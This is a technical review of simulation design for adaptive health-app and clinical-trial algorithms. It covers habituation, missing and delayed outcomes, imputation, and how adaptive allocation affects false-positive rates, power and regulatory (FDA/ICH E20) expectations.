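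At the first trial's 30% sending rate, the tally would have stayed around 6 and rarely passed 10. An algorithm that always sends with probability 0.8, the highest the second trial allowed, raises the tally to about 16. At that level, the simulator extrapolates burden from a regression fitted to much lower values. Gazi and colleagues describe a causal graph for the next version that also includes effects from one day to the next and from one week to the next.

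Karine and Marlin (2024), in *StepCountJITAI*, built a simulator in which messages directly affect later responses. Each simulated person has a habituation level $h$ between 0 and 1. With the default settings, it changes as follows:

$$h_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0.9\,h_t & \text{without a message} \\ \min(1,\ h_t + 0.05) & \text{with a message.} \end{cases}$$

In the settings of a later study, a message that suits the person's situation adds $200\,(1-h_{t+1})$ steps. A message that does not suit it adds none and raises the person's disengagement risk by 0.4 by default. If this risk passes a threshold, the person leaves and all later rewards are zero. The program can also vary these rates between people, by up to 25% in the main experiment.

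Suppose the app sends one message a day for 50 days, always suited to the situation. Habituation reaches 1 after 20 days, by which time the messages have added 1,900 steps, and later messages add none. Sending a message every other day adds about 3,300 steps with half as many messages. A contextual bandit would not find the second schedule even if it observed habituation perfectly, because a message never reduces the immediate reward.

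Giving the bandit a penalty of 120 steps per message would largely solve the problem. The bandit would pause whenever habituation rose too far, and its 25 messages would add about 3,350 steps in total. The penalty would do no harm if people never habituated, since each message would still add 200 steps. But if the message added only 50 steps, the same penalty would stop the app from ever sending it. A real app also cannot measure habituation directly and has to rely on a substitute, such as the HeartSteps tally.

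Full reinforcement learning can in principle learn the value of pausing by itself. In Karine and Marlin's simulations, it averaged about 3,000 total steps, compared with about 1,500 for posterior sampling. But each run included 1,500 simulated participations, far more than the 72 people in Oralytics or the 122 in MiWaves.

*Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) reports that contextual bandits tend to do better than full reinforcement learning when data are as limited as in a real trial. One reason, according to Trella and colleagues, is that with so little data an algorithm can make better decisions by giving future rewards less weight than they deserve, and a contextual bandit gives them none. A sweep therefore has to use the planned number of people, or it may favour an algorithm that could never learn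 enough in the real trial.

The 2025 study added days on which people cannot walk, for instance because of an injury. Messages on those days raise the risk of disengagement by 0.05 or 0.4, depending on the environment. Ordinary posterior sampling has no information about whether people can walk. A second version passes each proposed message to a language model, which can block it based on the person's own description of how they feel.

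When people had a 30% chance each day of becoming unable to walk, the version with the language model earned clearly more reward, and its lead was larger at the higher risk setting. In one such environment, all simulated people under ordinary posterior sampling stayed for the full 50 days when the increase was 0.05, but none did when it was 0.4. The two versions performed similarly when the daily chance was only 5%. Each comparison used only five repetitions.

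The version with the language model also earned more reward when people were often unable to walk than when they rarely were, even though people take no steps on those days, because blocking messages gave habituation time to fall. The most accurate language model judged 99.9% of the descriptions correctly but earned less than a smaller one that judged 88.1% correctly. The smaller model's mistakes were mostly unnecessary blocks, which may have helped by creating more pauses. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from sending fewer messages rather than from understanding the descriptions. The study did not include a comparison with posterior sampling that applies a penalty for each message, which would separate these two effects.

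## Varying missing and late data

In a live trial, some outcomes never arrive, and others arrive only after the algorithm has made several more decisions. The context at a decision point may also be unknown or wrong. A simulator that delivers every outcome immediately makes learning look easier than it will be in the trial. It can also favour the wrong candidate algorithm, because missing and late data affect algorithms differently.

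Five problems affect different steps of the learning loop, so each needs its own setting in the simulator:

| Problem | Example | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reward | A toothbrush never uploads a session | The decision adds nothing to the next update, or adds a guess |
| Missing context | The phone has no location at the decision point | The algorithm has to decide anyway, using a default value |
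| Wrongly measured context | A tracker labels a resting person as active | The algorithm learns the average effect over a mixture of situations |
| Late reward | A session uploads three days later | Decisions in between rely on older data |
| Late model update | The server relearns once a week | The rewards have arrived, but decisions still follow the old model |

### Why rewards go missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines which values are missing. Tackney and Villar (2025), in *Implementing response-adaptive designs when responses are missing*, produce all three types with one formula. Let $a$ be 1 if a person gets the treatment and $y$ be 1 if the outcome is a success. The probability that the outcome goes missing is

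$$P(\text{missing}) = \text{sigmoid}(\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 a + \alpha_2 y).$$

Outcomes are missing completely at random if $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are both zero. Every outcome then has the same chance of getting lost, as when a server fails for an hour. Outcomes are missing at random if $\alpha_2$ is zero, so that the chance depends only on things the algorithm observes, such as the action or the time of day. Outcomes are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself, even among people with the same action and context. For example, people who have started smoking again may stop answering a survey that asks whether they smoke.

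Data missing at random do little harm if the algorithm's model includes the variables that determine which data are missing. Suppose a message adds 10 seconds of brushing in the morning and nothing in the evening, and the app receives all morning sessions but only half the evening ones. A model with a single effect for all contexts would estimate 6.7 seconds instead of the true average of 5. A model that includes the time of day estimates both effects correctly, though it learns the evening one more slowly.

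Recorded data alone usually cannot show whether outcomes are missing at random, because checking would require the missing values. Designers therefore have to vary $\alpha_2$, just as they vary the effect of an untried message. It helps to keep the total amount of missing data fixed when they do. Tackney and Villar simulate one setting in which 14% of all outcomes are missing, and another in which 5% of successes and 18% of failures are missing. With a success rate of 28%, the second setting also loses about 14% overall, so any difference in the results comes from which outcomes are missing. Missing-data rates fitted to earlier records will be too low if those records exclude disengaged users.

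### A useless message that seems to work

Suppose a message has no effect, and people go for a planned walk half the time with or without it. The app records every walk. It records a missed walk 90% of the time if it sent no message, but only 60% of the time if it did, because people who ignored a prompt tend to avoid the app afterwards. For every 100 decisions of each kind, the algorithm receives:

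| | Successes recorded | Failures recorded | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 45 | 0.53 |
| Message | 50 | 30 | 0.63 |

The message seems to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, so the algorithm learns to send it. After 400 decisions split equally between the two actions (about as many as seven MiWaves participants provide), the standard error of the difference is about 0.05. Posterior sampling would then typically send the message with probability 0.97, before any limits on that probability. Collecting more data shrinks the standard error but not the bias, so the probability of sending the message moves closer to 1.

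Filling each gap with a random success or failure, drawn at the observed rate for that action, leaves the rates at 0.53 and 0.63 and makes the sample look larger than it is. Weighting the recorded outcomes by each action's overall recording rate does not help either, because all outcomes under the same action get the same weight.

Counting every missing outcome as a failure gives the correct rate of 0.50 for both actions only because the app never loses a success. If it lost a fifth of the successes after a message, this rule would give 0.40 with a message and 0.50 without, and the algorithm would learn to withhold a harmless message. A zero-effect environment with unequal recording rates is therefore a useful addition to a sweep, because any preference for one action must come from the missing data.

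### Ignoring missing rewards or filling them in

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, tested nine algorithms and fixed equal randomization in simulated clinical trials of two treatments. The treatments were equally good in five scenarios, and one was better in the other seven. The trials had 82 to 526 patients, and up to half the outcomes were missing for one or both treatments. Whether an outcome was missing depended on the treatment but not on the outcome itself, so the data were missing at random. Most results are averages over 10,000 simulated trials.

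Chen and colleagues first let the algorithms ignore missing outcomes. When both treatments were equally good and had outcomes missing at the same rate, the allocation of patients hardly changed. When outcomes were missing for only one treatment, the effect on allocation depended on how the algorithm explores. In one example, the trial has 200 patients, both treatments succeed 90% of the time, and half the outcomes for one treatment are missing.

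In this example, an upper confidence bound algorithm assigned 66% of patients to the treatment with missing outcomes. The algorithm adds a bonus to each treatment's estimated success rate, and the bonus shrinks as more of that treatment's outcomes are observed. When the treatments are equally good, this keeps the number of observed outcomes roughly equal. If half the outcomes on one treatment never arrive, the algorithm therefore assigns about two patients to that treatment for every one on the other, or 67% of the total.

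A greedy algorithm, which always picks the treatment with the higher current estimate, did the opposite and gave 63% of patients to the treatment with complete records. Its estimates start at 0.5, and with a true success rate of 90%, almost every recorded outcome raises them. A missing outcome leaves the estimate at 0.5, so the other treatment moves ahead and the algorithm may never return to the first. (The paper's notation for this example puts the missing outcomes on the other treatment, which contradicts its explanation of both results.)

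Missing data had little effect on posterior sampling when the treatments were equally good. One likely reason is that fewer outcomes make its posterior less certain, which moves the probability of assigning each treatment towards one half.

When one treatment was better, missing data usually reduced the share of patients who received it. The reduction was largest with the upper confidence bound algorithm. With success rates of 10% and 20%, and half the outcomes missing on the worse treatment, this algorithm assigned only about half the patients to the better one, about the same as a coin toss would. The reduction was small with posterior sampling.

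Chen and colleagues chose most of the trial sizes to give 90% power under equal allocation, but they did not report how missing data changed the power. They measured allocation and observed successes, but the second measure can mislead. When half the outcomes on the better treatment were missing, some algorithms recorded fewer successes than equal randomization, even though they gave more patients the better treatment. In a sweep, designers can avoid this problem by scoring candidate algorithms on all the rewards the simulator generated, including those the algorithm never received.

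They then tried imputation, filling each gap with a random draw at the treatment's current observed success rate. This largely solved the problem for algorithms that explore a lot, because the filled-in outcomes count as observations, so the bonus for a treatment with missing data shrinks at the normal rate. It did not help greedy algorithms when success rates were high, and it made the Gittins index worse. This rule values each treatment by its possible future successes, so it also favours uncertain options. With success rates of 80% and 90% and half the outcomes missing, imputation reduced the share of patients who got the better treatment under this rule from about 90% to 80%.

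The filled-in values can do harm because they come from biased estimates. If $N$ is the number of patients on a treatment and $\hat p$ is its observed success rate, then with complete data

$$\text{Bias}(\hat p) = -\frac{\text{Cov}(N, \hat p)}{E[N]}.$$

An adaptive algorithm gives more patients to a treatment that looks good, so the covariance between a treatment's number of patients and its estimated effect is positive, and the estimate is too low on average. A treatment whose early results are poor by chance gets few further patients, so its low estimate stays uncorrected. Imputation then repeats the low estimate in the filled-in data. The bias is largest for greedy algorithms, because their allocation depends most strongly on the current estimates.

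### When the missing outcomes are the bad ones

The 2020 review *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* described outcomes missing not at random as unexplored in adaptive trials. Tackney and Villar studied this problem using a trial of two smartphone apps for quitting smoking, iCanQuit and QuitGuide. The real trial randomized 2,415 people equally between the apps and was missing 14% of outcomes for iCanQuit and 11% for QuitGuide. Counting people with missing outcomes as smokers lowered the odds ratio in favour of iCanQuit only slightly, from 1.49 to 1.40.

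For the simulations, they replaced equal randomization with adaptive algorithms and used 1,622 participants and 10,000 repetitions. Either both apps had a success rate of 28%, or QuitGuide had 21% and iCanQuit 28%. They compared four ways of handling missing outcomes:

- Ignore them.
- Fill each gap once, at the app's current observed success rate.
- Fill all the gaps again whenever new data arrive, so that early guesses do not persist.
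- Count every missing person as a smoker.

In one setting with equally good apps, outcomes were missing for 5% of successes and 18% of failures with QuitGuide, and for 3% and 12% with iCanQuit. This made the recorded success rates about 31% for QuitGuide and 30% for iCanQuit. That one-point difference was enough for several algorithms, including posterior sampling, to favour QuitGuide when they ignored the missing outcomes or filled them in from observed rates. When people with missing outcomes were counted as smokers, the rates became 26.6% for QuitGuide and 27.2% for iCanQuit, and the same algorithms favoured iCanQuit.

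In a more extreme setting, half of QuitGuide's outcomes were missing and only 2% of iCanQuit's, regardless of success. Again both apps were equally good. Algorithms that explored heavily favoured QuitGuide if they ignored the missing outcomes, as in the 2022 study. Filling in the missing outcomes from observed rates pushed posterior sampling and several other algorithms towards iCanQuit, because the estimate for QuitGuide was biased further downwards. Filling in each one only once also made it more common for one app to receive almost all participants.

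When iCanQuit was truly better, every adaptive algorithm gave it to more than half the participants on average, although missing data sometimes reduced the share. With missing rates of 14% and 11%, close to those in the real trial, the allocation barely changed. When the rates may differ between treatments, Tackney and Villar recommend simulating the design and advise against using the one-time filling rule for posterior sampling.

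Each candidate in a sweep should therefore combine an algorithm with a rule for missing rewards, because the result depends on both. Rules differ by field. *A response-adaptive randomization procedure for multi-armed clinical trials with normally distributed outcomes*, which deals partly with cancer trials, fills in deaths and dropouts with values from the lower tail of the outcome distribution, assuming these patients did badly. *Implementing response-adaptive randomisation in stratified rare-disease trials* cites simulations by Biswas and Rao in which imputing the average improved statistical power, but only under the assumption that data were missing at random.

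MiWaves avoids most of the missing-data problem by assigning a reward of 0 when someone ignores the app. This suits an algorithm that aims to increase app use. It would be less suitable if the reward measured cannabis use, because ignoring the app is weak evidence of whether someone used cannabis that day.

### Missing and mistaken contexts

An algorithm can leave a missing reward out of its next update, but it still has to make a decision when the context is missing. Designers can substitute a default or the last known value, add "unknown" as a possible value, or send messages with a fixed probability until the context is available.

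*MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* sets the recent cannabis use feature to 1 by default at a person's first decision point, when no check-in exists, because participants probably use cannabis regularly. But the paper codes recent use as 0 and no recent use as 1, so either the value or the explanation is wrong. The error would affect only the first of 60 decisions. A wrong default would matter much more for a feature that is often missing.

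Context can also be present but wrong. Suppose a message raises the reward by 0.3 standard deviations when a person is free and lowers it by 0.1 when they are busy, and people are free half the time. Always sending gains 0.10 per decision, and sending only to free people gains 0.15. If the phone detects the situation correctly 80% of the time, a message sent when it detects "free" gains 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22 on average. Sending only then gains 0.11 per decision, barely more than always sending. Below 75% accuracy, always sending gains more, so the algorithm should ignore the detector.

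A detector that reports a probability is more useful than one that reports only the most likely label. In this example, a message helps on average whenever the chance that the person is free exceeds 25%. An algorithm that receives only the label would skip someone with a 40% chance of being free, although a message would gain 0.06 on average.

Karine, Klasnja and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*, using a forerunner of the StepCountJITAI simulator. Giving the algorithm the context detector's probabilities instead of its best guess mattered more as the detected context became less certain. They also hid the simulated person's habituation and risk of disengagement from the algorithms. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the decision rule directly instead of first estimating the value of each action, still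 performed well.

If a simulator always gives the algorithm the true context, a sweep will overstate the value of algorithms with detailed context models. Designers can prevent this by generating rewards from the true context and giving the algorithm a version with realistic errors.

Robotics researchers have built similar tests, such as the Real-World RL suite, released with *An Empirical Investigation of the Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020). The suite adds adjustable problems to standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a body walk. Observations, actions and rewards can arrive late, and sensors can be noisy, stick at one value or drop out for several steps. The researchers first varied the problems separately, then combined them at easy, medium and hard levels. The algorithms' performance fell sharply when several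 problems occurred together. The tasks allow far more practice than a health trial does, so the suite is more useful as a model for designing sweeps than as a source of numbers.

### Late rewards

The algorithm continues to make decisions before late rewards arrive. Clinical trial statisticians use the term "pipeline" for patients whose outcomes are still pending. A randomized algorithm handles late rewards better than a deterministic one. If no new outcomes arrive, an upper confidence bound algorithm tends to keep choosing the same action, whereas posterior sampling continues to try both actions.

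In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011), Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li ran posterior (Thompson) sampling and an upper confidence bound algorithm for a million simulated decisions, supplying the outcomes in batches. With batches of 32, posterior sampling's regret was about 4% higher than with immediate outcomes. With batches of 1,000, regret was about 6.5 times as high as with immediate outcomes for posterior sampling and 9.4 times as high for the upper confidence bound algorithm.

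A batch of 1,000 is 0.1% of a million decisions. At full enrolment, Oralytics would have about 40 people in the study at once and collect 560 decisions a week, almost 6% of the trial's total. A delay that is trivial for an advertising system can therefore be a serious problem for a health app.

Williamson, Jacko and Jaki (2021), in *Generalisations of a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Randomisation Procedure*, simulated a trial of 75 patients. Their algorithm plans ahead for the whole trial, gives its preferred treatment with probability 0.9, and penalizes plans that leave too few patients on either treatment. The treatments had success rates of 50% and 10%. Without delay, about 83% of patients received the better one. This share fell to 73% when each outcome arrived only after 25 more patients had joined, and to about 60% with a delay of 50 patients, compared with 50% under equal randomization.

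Statistical power rose as the delay grew because the algorithm had less opportunity to create unequal groups. A delay therefore reduces the benefit to participants but can make the later analysis easier. At a delay of five patients, the algorithm without the randomization and penalties gave about 91% of patients the better treatment, but its power was only about 50%.

Random delays reduced the algorithm's performance less than fixed ones. When the average delay was 100 patients, longer than the entire trial, about 67% of patients still received the better treatment. With a fixed delay of that length, the algorithm would learn nothing before the last patient joined. With random delays, a few outcomes arrive early (about two by the time the twentieth patient joins in Williamson and colleagues' model), and a few outcomes can be enough to reveal a large difference between treatments. A simulator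 that gives every patient the average delay may understate what an algorithm can learn.

Delay also affects trials that adapt their size instead of their allocation. Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Outcome Delay*, simulated trials that planned for 202 patients over 24 months and recalculated this number from the outcomes of the first 70. If the standard deviation of the outcomes is 0.9, lower than planned, the trial needs only 164 patients. (The paper gives 0.9 as the variance, but 164 is the right number for a standard deviation of 0.9.) If outcomes take 12 months to arrive and recruitment continues at an even pace, about 101 more patients join during the wait, for a total of 171. In the simulations, such a trial had about a 50% chance of recruiting more patients than the recalculation required.

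This happened in a real trial of two painkillers. The investigators planned to recalculate the sample size after 600 patients had completed four weeks of treatment, and recruited about 200 more while they waited. The recalculation showed that 580 would have been enough, but the trial ended with 787. Delay did much less harm in simulations where outcomes varied more than expected, because the trial needed the extra patients anyway. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that delay does the most harm when a team may have overestimated its sample size.

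### Using an earlier reward instead

If the outcome that matters arrives too late, designers can give the algorithm a substitute that arrives sooner. The 2022 Oralytics design used brushing time instead of the quality score for this reason. It also left out a context feature that would not have reached the algorithm in time for its decisions.

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial that sends notifications to people with high blood pressure when they arrive at a grocery store or restaurant. The researchers wanted to know whether people chose food with less salt, but they decided against surveys, partly because many answers would be missing. The reward is instead whether the participant opens the app within 30 minutes, which the phone records automatically. The team expects this substitute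 to become less accurate towards the end of the study, because people who have learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app. The algorithm may then send fewer notifications than the team would like. They accepted this because participants may also be tired of notifications by then.

A fast substitute for a delayed outcome can also lead an algorithm to the worst action. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace that sends five versions of a marketing notification and measures sales over 30 days. Its algorithm learned from a same-day signal. Customers who gave this signal were more likely to buy, but the versions that produced more of it tended to sell less, with a rank correlation of about –0.8. With only five versions, this estimate is very uncertain. In a simulation that reproduced the problem with a known ground truth, an algorithm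 that maximized the fast signal did 50% worse than choosing a message at random.

The alternative is to wait for the real outcome. In another simulation, Lee and colleagues delayed the reward by 0, 7 or 14 days. Each delay shifted the whole learning curve later by the same number of days, and with a 14-day delay the algorithm did not settle on the best actions within the 60-day simulation. If it did settle with a 7-day delay, it must have needed between 46 and 53 days without any delay, so the 14-day delay prevented it from settling only because the simulation had little time to spare.

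One study compared two rewards that favour the same actions, one that the algorithm always observes and one that it observes for 10% of decisions. When the algorithm learned from the complete dataset, it found the best policy with either reward. But when the simulation delivered the data step by step, the algorithm initially did up to 50 percentage points better with the reward it always observed. Public data on forest types showed a similar but smaller difference. Designers who compare rewards only on a complete dataset would miss this difference.

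### How often the model updates

An algorithm can also be slow to use the data it already has, because a reward doesn't affect decisions until the next update. If a MiWaves participant joins just after an update, a model that relearns weekly has not yet learned from about 21% of that person's earlier outcomes at an average decision point. With daily updates, the figure is less than 2%. This helps explain why candidates that relearned daily beat those that relearned weekly in every MiWaves environment.

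Every day, the deployed MiWaves algorithm updates its estimates of how messages affect people. It re-estimates the noise and the variation between people only weekly. These are harder to estimate, and their estimates should change more slowly as data accumulate.

LowSalt4Life 2 updates far less often, two and four months after each person joins. Gonzalez and colleagues would have expected behaviour to change meaningfully from month to month, but refitting their model that often for every participant would have cost too much. They also expected only two to four decision points a week, and wanted enough data for each update to make a difference. A participant would have about 17 to 35 decision points in the first two months. The app sends a notification at 80% of these, leaving three to seven without one for comparison. The first personalized rules must therefore rely heavily on other people's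 data.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Group Efficient Randomized-Adaptive Designs with Delayed and Missing Responses*, adapt a clinical trial design to update weekly, every two weeks or monthly instead of after each patient. They prove that the adapted design keeps the main large-sample properties of the original, even with delays and outcomes missing at random. This offers some reassurance about infrequent updates, but a large-sample result cannot show how much a trial of 72 people would lose by updating less often, so designers still have to simulate the update schedule they intend to use.

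The delays in a real system add up. Suppose a toothbrush uploads a session two days late, the server waits up to a week for its next update, and the person does not open the app to fetch the new instructions for another three days. An outcome can then take up to 12 days to influence that person's messages, or 24 of the 140 decision points in Oralytics. The delays are also likely to occur together, because someone who rarely opens the app will send data and receive new instructions late. A simulator that draws each delay independently will include too few of these people. They may also be the people who brush least, in which case average results would not show how poorly the algorithm serves them.

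## False positives and statistical power across scenarios

An adaptive algorithm uses early results, which are partly due to chance, to decide how many people receive each treatment. This can bias the estimates of treatment effects, and it changes how often researchers draw the wrong conclusion about whether a treatment works. A false positive (or Type I error) is a conclusion that a treatment works when it does not. Power is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. Statisticians call the false positive rate and power operating characteristics of a trial design.

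### How adaptive allocation distorts a comparison

Suppose an online course tests two explanations of a concept. Quiz scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10 with either one. The first 40 students are split evenly between the two. One explanation will come out ahead by chance, on average by 71.3 to 68.7. The algorithm then gives the leading explanation to 54 of the next 60 students and the other to six.

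The new students average 70 with both explanations. The 54 who get the leading explanation bring its average down to 70.3, but the six who get the trailing one are too few to offset much of its early bad luck, and its average ends at 69.0. Each explanation is equally likely to trail, so the estimate for each is 0.3 points too low on average. If the second group had also been split evenly, the averages would have ended at 70.5 and 69.5, and neither estimate would be biased.

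Bias does not always produce more false positives. Here a standard test at the 5% level still gives a false positive in exactly 5% of trials, assuming the analyst knows the standard deviation. The leader's advantage is too large on average, but it also varies less between trials than the test assumes, and the two errors cancel. They no longer cancel if the split depends on the size of the gap. If the algorithm uses the 54–6 split only when the gap exceeds four points, and otherwise splits evenly, the false-positive rate rises to about 5.6%, because the algorithm stops correcting the early gaps that are largest by chance.

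Algorithms that adjust the split after every student can do much worse. *Statistical Consequences of Using Multi-armed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* (Rafferty, Ying and Williams, 2019) simulated bandit algorithms that assign students to versions of a lesson. Students benefited on average, but false positives were twice as frequent as expected, and the experiments needed at least twice as many participants to reach 80% power. Starting the algorithm with optimistic assumptions about every version recovered some of the power with little loss to students.

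Change over time causes a larger problem, because unequal allocation then distorts the overall averages, as in the online shop's test of two layouts. If students in the second stage score five points higher whichever explanation they receive, a test of the overall averages gives a false positive in 35% of trials.

The analyst can avoid this by comparing the explanations within each stage. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the difference between the explanations in each stage, divided by its standard error. The analyst combines them with weights chosen before the trial, such as

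$$Z = \sqrt{0.4}\,Z_1 + \sqrt{0.6}\,Z_2 .$$

If the explanations are equally good, $Z_2$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 whichever way the second stage splits. So does $Z$, because the squared weights add up to 1. The test therefore keeps its 5% rate, but it has less power, since six students give only a rough estimate for the trailing explanation. For this example, the three approaches compare as follows:

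| | Even split, overall averages | Adaptive split, overall averages | Adaptive split, within stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, no change over time | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| False positives, later students 2 points better | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| False positives, later students 5 points better | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| False positives, later students 2 points worse | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Power if one explanation is 5.6 points better | 80% | 69% | 57% |
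| Students out of 100 who get the better explanation | 50 | 72 | 72 |

In the last two rows, the adaptive design gives the better explanation to 22 more students but reduces power by 11 or 23 percentage points, depending on the analysis. Missing outcomes would reduce power further. The fourth row shows why a sweep should include trends in both directions. A team that tested only a decline would wrongly conclude that the overall averages were safe.

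With more than two treatments, the algorithm may also fail to find the best one. In simulated five-arm trials with up to 250 or 500 patients, several common forms of response-adaptive randomization (changing the assignment probabilities as outcomes arrive) were very unlikely to select a superior treatment. A version that began with equal randomization and then kept every probability between 0.10 and 0.90 worked acceptably, but it was still less likely to select a superior treatment than equal randomization throughout.

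A trial that assigns people to an app or no app with fixed probabilities avoids much of this, since the algorithm does not decide who gets the app. But if the algorithm pools data across participants, early participants' outcomes affect the messages later participants receive. An analysis that treats app users as independent may then understate the uncertainty.

### Sweeping scenarios with and without an effect

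Real clinical trials have more stages and more complicated rules than the course example, so statisticians usually cannot calculate these error rates with a formula. Instead, they simulate the trial in many scenarios. In the first set, the treatment has no effect, and they vary everything else that could influence the result, including the control group's success rate, the speed of recruitment and the drop-out rate. Recruitment speed determines how many outcomes the algorithm has seen when it assigns the next patient. They then repeat the scenarios with treatment effects of several sizes.

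Five control success rates, three recruitment speeds and three drop-out rates give 45 scenarios without an effect. Combining each of these with three effect sizes gives another 135. The statisticians report the false-positive rate for each scenario without an effect and the power for each scenario with one, usually along with the average number of patients and the bias of the estimated effect.

The worst scenario matters more than the average for false positives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically expects a one-sided test at a level of 0.025, meaning a useless drug should seem to work in at most 2.5% of trials. The FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) defines the false-positive rate as the maximum over all scenarios in which the drug has no effect. A design with a false-positive rate of 1% in 44 of these scenarios and 6% in a 45th therefore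 has an overall rate of at least 6%. Power has no equivalent rule, because no design can have high power for every effect, however small.

The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends that simulations include a benchmark whose behaviour statisticians already understand, such as a trial that does not adapt. The document is a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree common guidelines. It also advises companies to look beyond averages, for example at the full range of sample sizes, and to describe individual simulated trials that ended in different ways. Sweeps for health apps could easily include similar descriptions of individual cases. The record of one simulated person who received a message at almost every decision point can reveal a fault that an average hides.

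### How many simulated trials a sweep needs

A simulated false-positive rate is an estimate, and it varies from one set of simulations to the next. If the true rate is $p$ and the team simulates $M$ trials, the standard error of the estimate (the Monte Carlo error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}.$$

If a design's true false positive rate is 2.5%, an estimate from 500 simulated trials has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.025 \times 0.975 / 500} \approx 0.007$ and will usually fall between 1.1% and 3.9%. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 takes $0.025 \times 0.975 / 0.001^2$, or about 24,400 trials. According to the FDA's E20 draft, it may be important to use 100,000 or more trials per scenario, which brings the standard error down to 0.0005.

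Fewer trials may be enough to estimate power. If the true power is 80%, 500 trials give a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the 80% in the table above from the 69%.

Simulation error matters more when a team looks for the worst of many scenarios. Suppose all 45 scenarios without an effect have a true false positive rate of exactly 2.5%. With 500 simulated trials each, the highest estimate will be around 4% by chance alone, so a sound design will seem to fail. With 100,000 trials each, the highest will be around 2.6%, but the sweep takes 4.5 million trials. The team can instead start with a few thousand trials per scenario and then rerun the worst scenarios with new random numbers.

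The sweeps behind Oralytics and MiWaves ran 100 and 500 simulated trials, respectively, for each pairing of candidate algorithm and environment. Those numbers suit a comparison of average rewards. But with 100 trials and a true false positive rate of 2.5%, a team would expect two or three false positives, and its estimate of the rate would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A sweep of that size could hardly distinguish an analysis with the intended error rate from one with twice that rate. A team that wants to use the same simulator to check its final analysis needs many more runs, at least in the environments without an effect.

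### Why a grid does not prove control

Running more simulated trials makes the estimate at each point of a grid more precise but gives no information about the values between the points. Suppose researchers give 50 patients a new drug and 50 a control, and will conclude that the drug works if it has at least ten more successes. They simulate the trial without a drug effect at success rates of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. The false-positive rate is about 0.1% at 10% and 90%, and 1.9% at 30% and 70%, so it seems to stay below 2.5%. At a success rate of 50%, which they did not simulate, the false-positive rate is 2.8%.

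In this case, the difference between the two groups varies most when the success rate is 50%, so the false-positive rate rises up to that point and then falls. One simulation at 50% would have covered the whole range. The FDA's E20 draft mentions this kind of monotonicity argument as a way to justify the spacing of a grid. Under the draft, companies should also use clinical knowledge to show that the grid spans every plausible value.

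Smith and Villar (2017), in *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, simulated trials whose outcomes follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation. The algorithm gives the next patient the treatment with the highest Gittins index. For these outcomes, the index is the treatment's average outcome so far plus a bonus that shrinks as more patients receive that treatment. This design can produce too many false positives, so they propose using simulation to correct the test.

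To make such a correction, statisticians simulate many trials in which all treatments are equal, calculate the test statistic in each, and set the significance threshold at the value that only 2.5% of the simulated trials exceed. This threshold is generally right only for the simulated scenario, but in Smith and Villar's design it doesn't depend on the average outcome that the treatments share. Adding five points to every patient's outcome raises every index by five, so the algorithm makes the same choices and the differences between treatments stay the same. The threshold does depend on the average if the average changes during the trial. It also does if outcomes are recorded as success or failure, because the success rate affects both the variation and the algorithm's choices.

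Most adaptive designs involve several unknown quantities, with no such argument for any of them. According to the FDA's E20 draft, nobody can simulate every setting consistent with no benefit, even for the simplest designs. Relying on simulation to show that a design's false-positive rate is acceptable therefore adds uncertainty, and regulators expect the company to justify the design further.

To reduce the risk of missing a violation, the team can simulate more scenarios near the one with the highest false positive rate so far, or run an adversarial search for the worst scenario. Both methods still leave gaps, but they concentrate the simulations where a violation is most likely.

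### What regulators accept

The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials is final and remains the agency's policy, although its recommendations do not bind companies. The FDA published E20 in September 2025 as a draft marked "Not for implementation." *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), from the Swiss drug regulator Swissmedic, reports that the council adopted only one final guideline at its June 2026 meeting, on good clinical practice, so E20 was still a draft then.

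E20 accepts response-adaptive randomization but lists several problems with it. The most serious is the one in the course example, where a change over time makes a useless treatment seem to work. The draft asks companies to consider how long the trial will last and how likely care or patients are to change in that time, as they might during a fast-moving epidemic. One solution it mentions is to change the assignment probabilities only once or a few times and combine the stages with weights fixed in advance, as in the formula above. Another is a re-randomization test, in which the analyst keeps the recorded outcomes, reruns the random assignment many times under the trial's own rules, and checks how often a difference at least as large as the real one appears. The draft warns that a design with such a test may have less power than one with fixed probabilities.

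E20 discourages rules that assign patients without randomness, because staff could predict the next assignment. This would count against the plain Gittins index, which always picks the treatment with the highest value. Posterior sampling randomizes, but a company would still have to show that its final analysis controls false positives.

The FDA issued separate guidance on Bayesian methods in 2026, and E20 also has a section on them. Bayesian methods combine earlier beliefs with new data, as posterior sampling does. The simplest case in E20 is a trial that uses Bayesian calculations to decide when to adapt and a conventional test for the final conclusion. Such a trial must meet the same standards as any other.

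When the conclusion itself depends on earlier data, the company also has to justify its choice of that data and simulate trials in which the new results conflict with the old. ICH members have not fully agreed on this section, and a footnote invites comments on when Bayesian methods should be acceptable.

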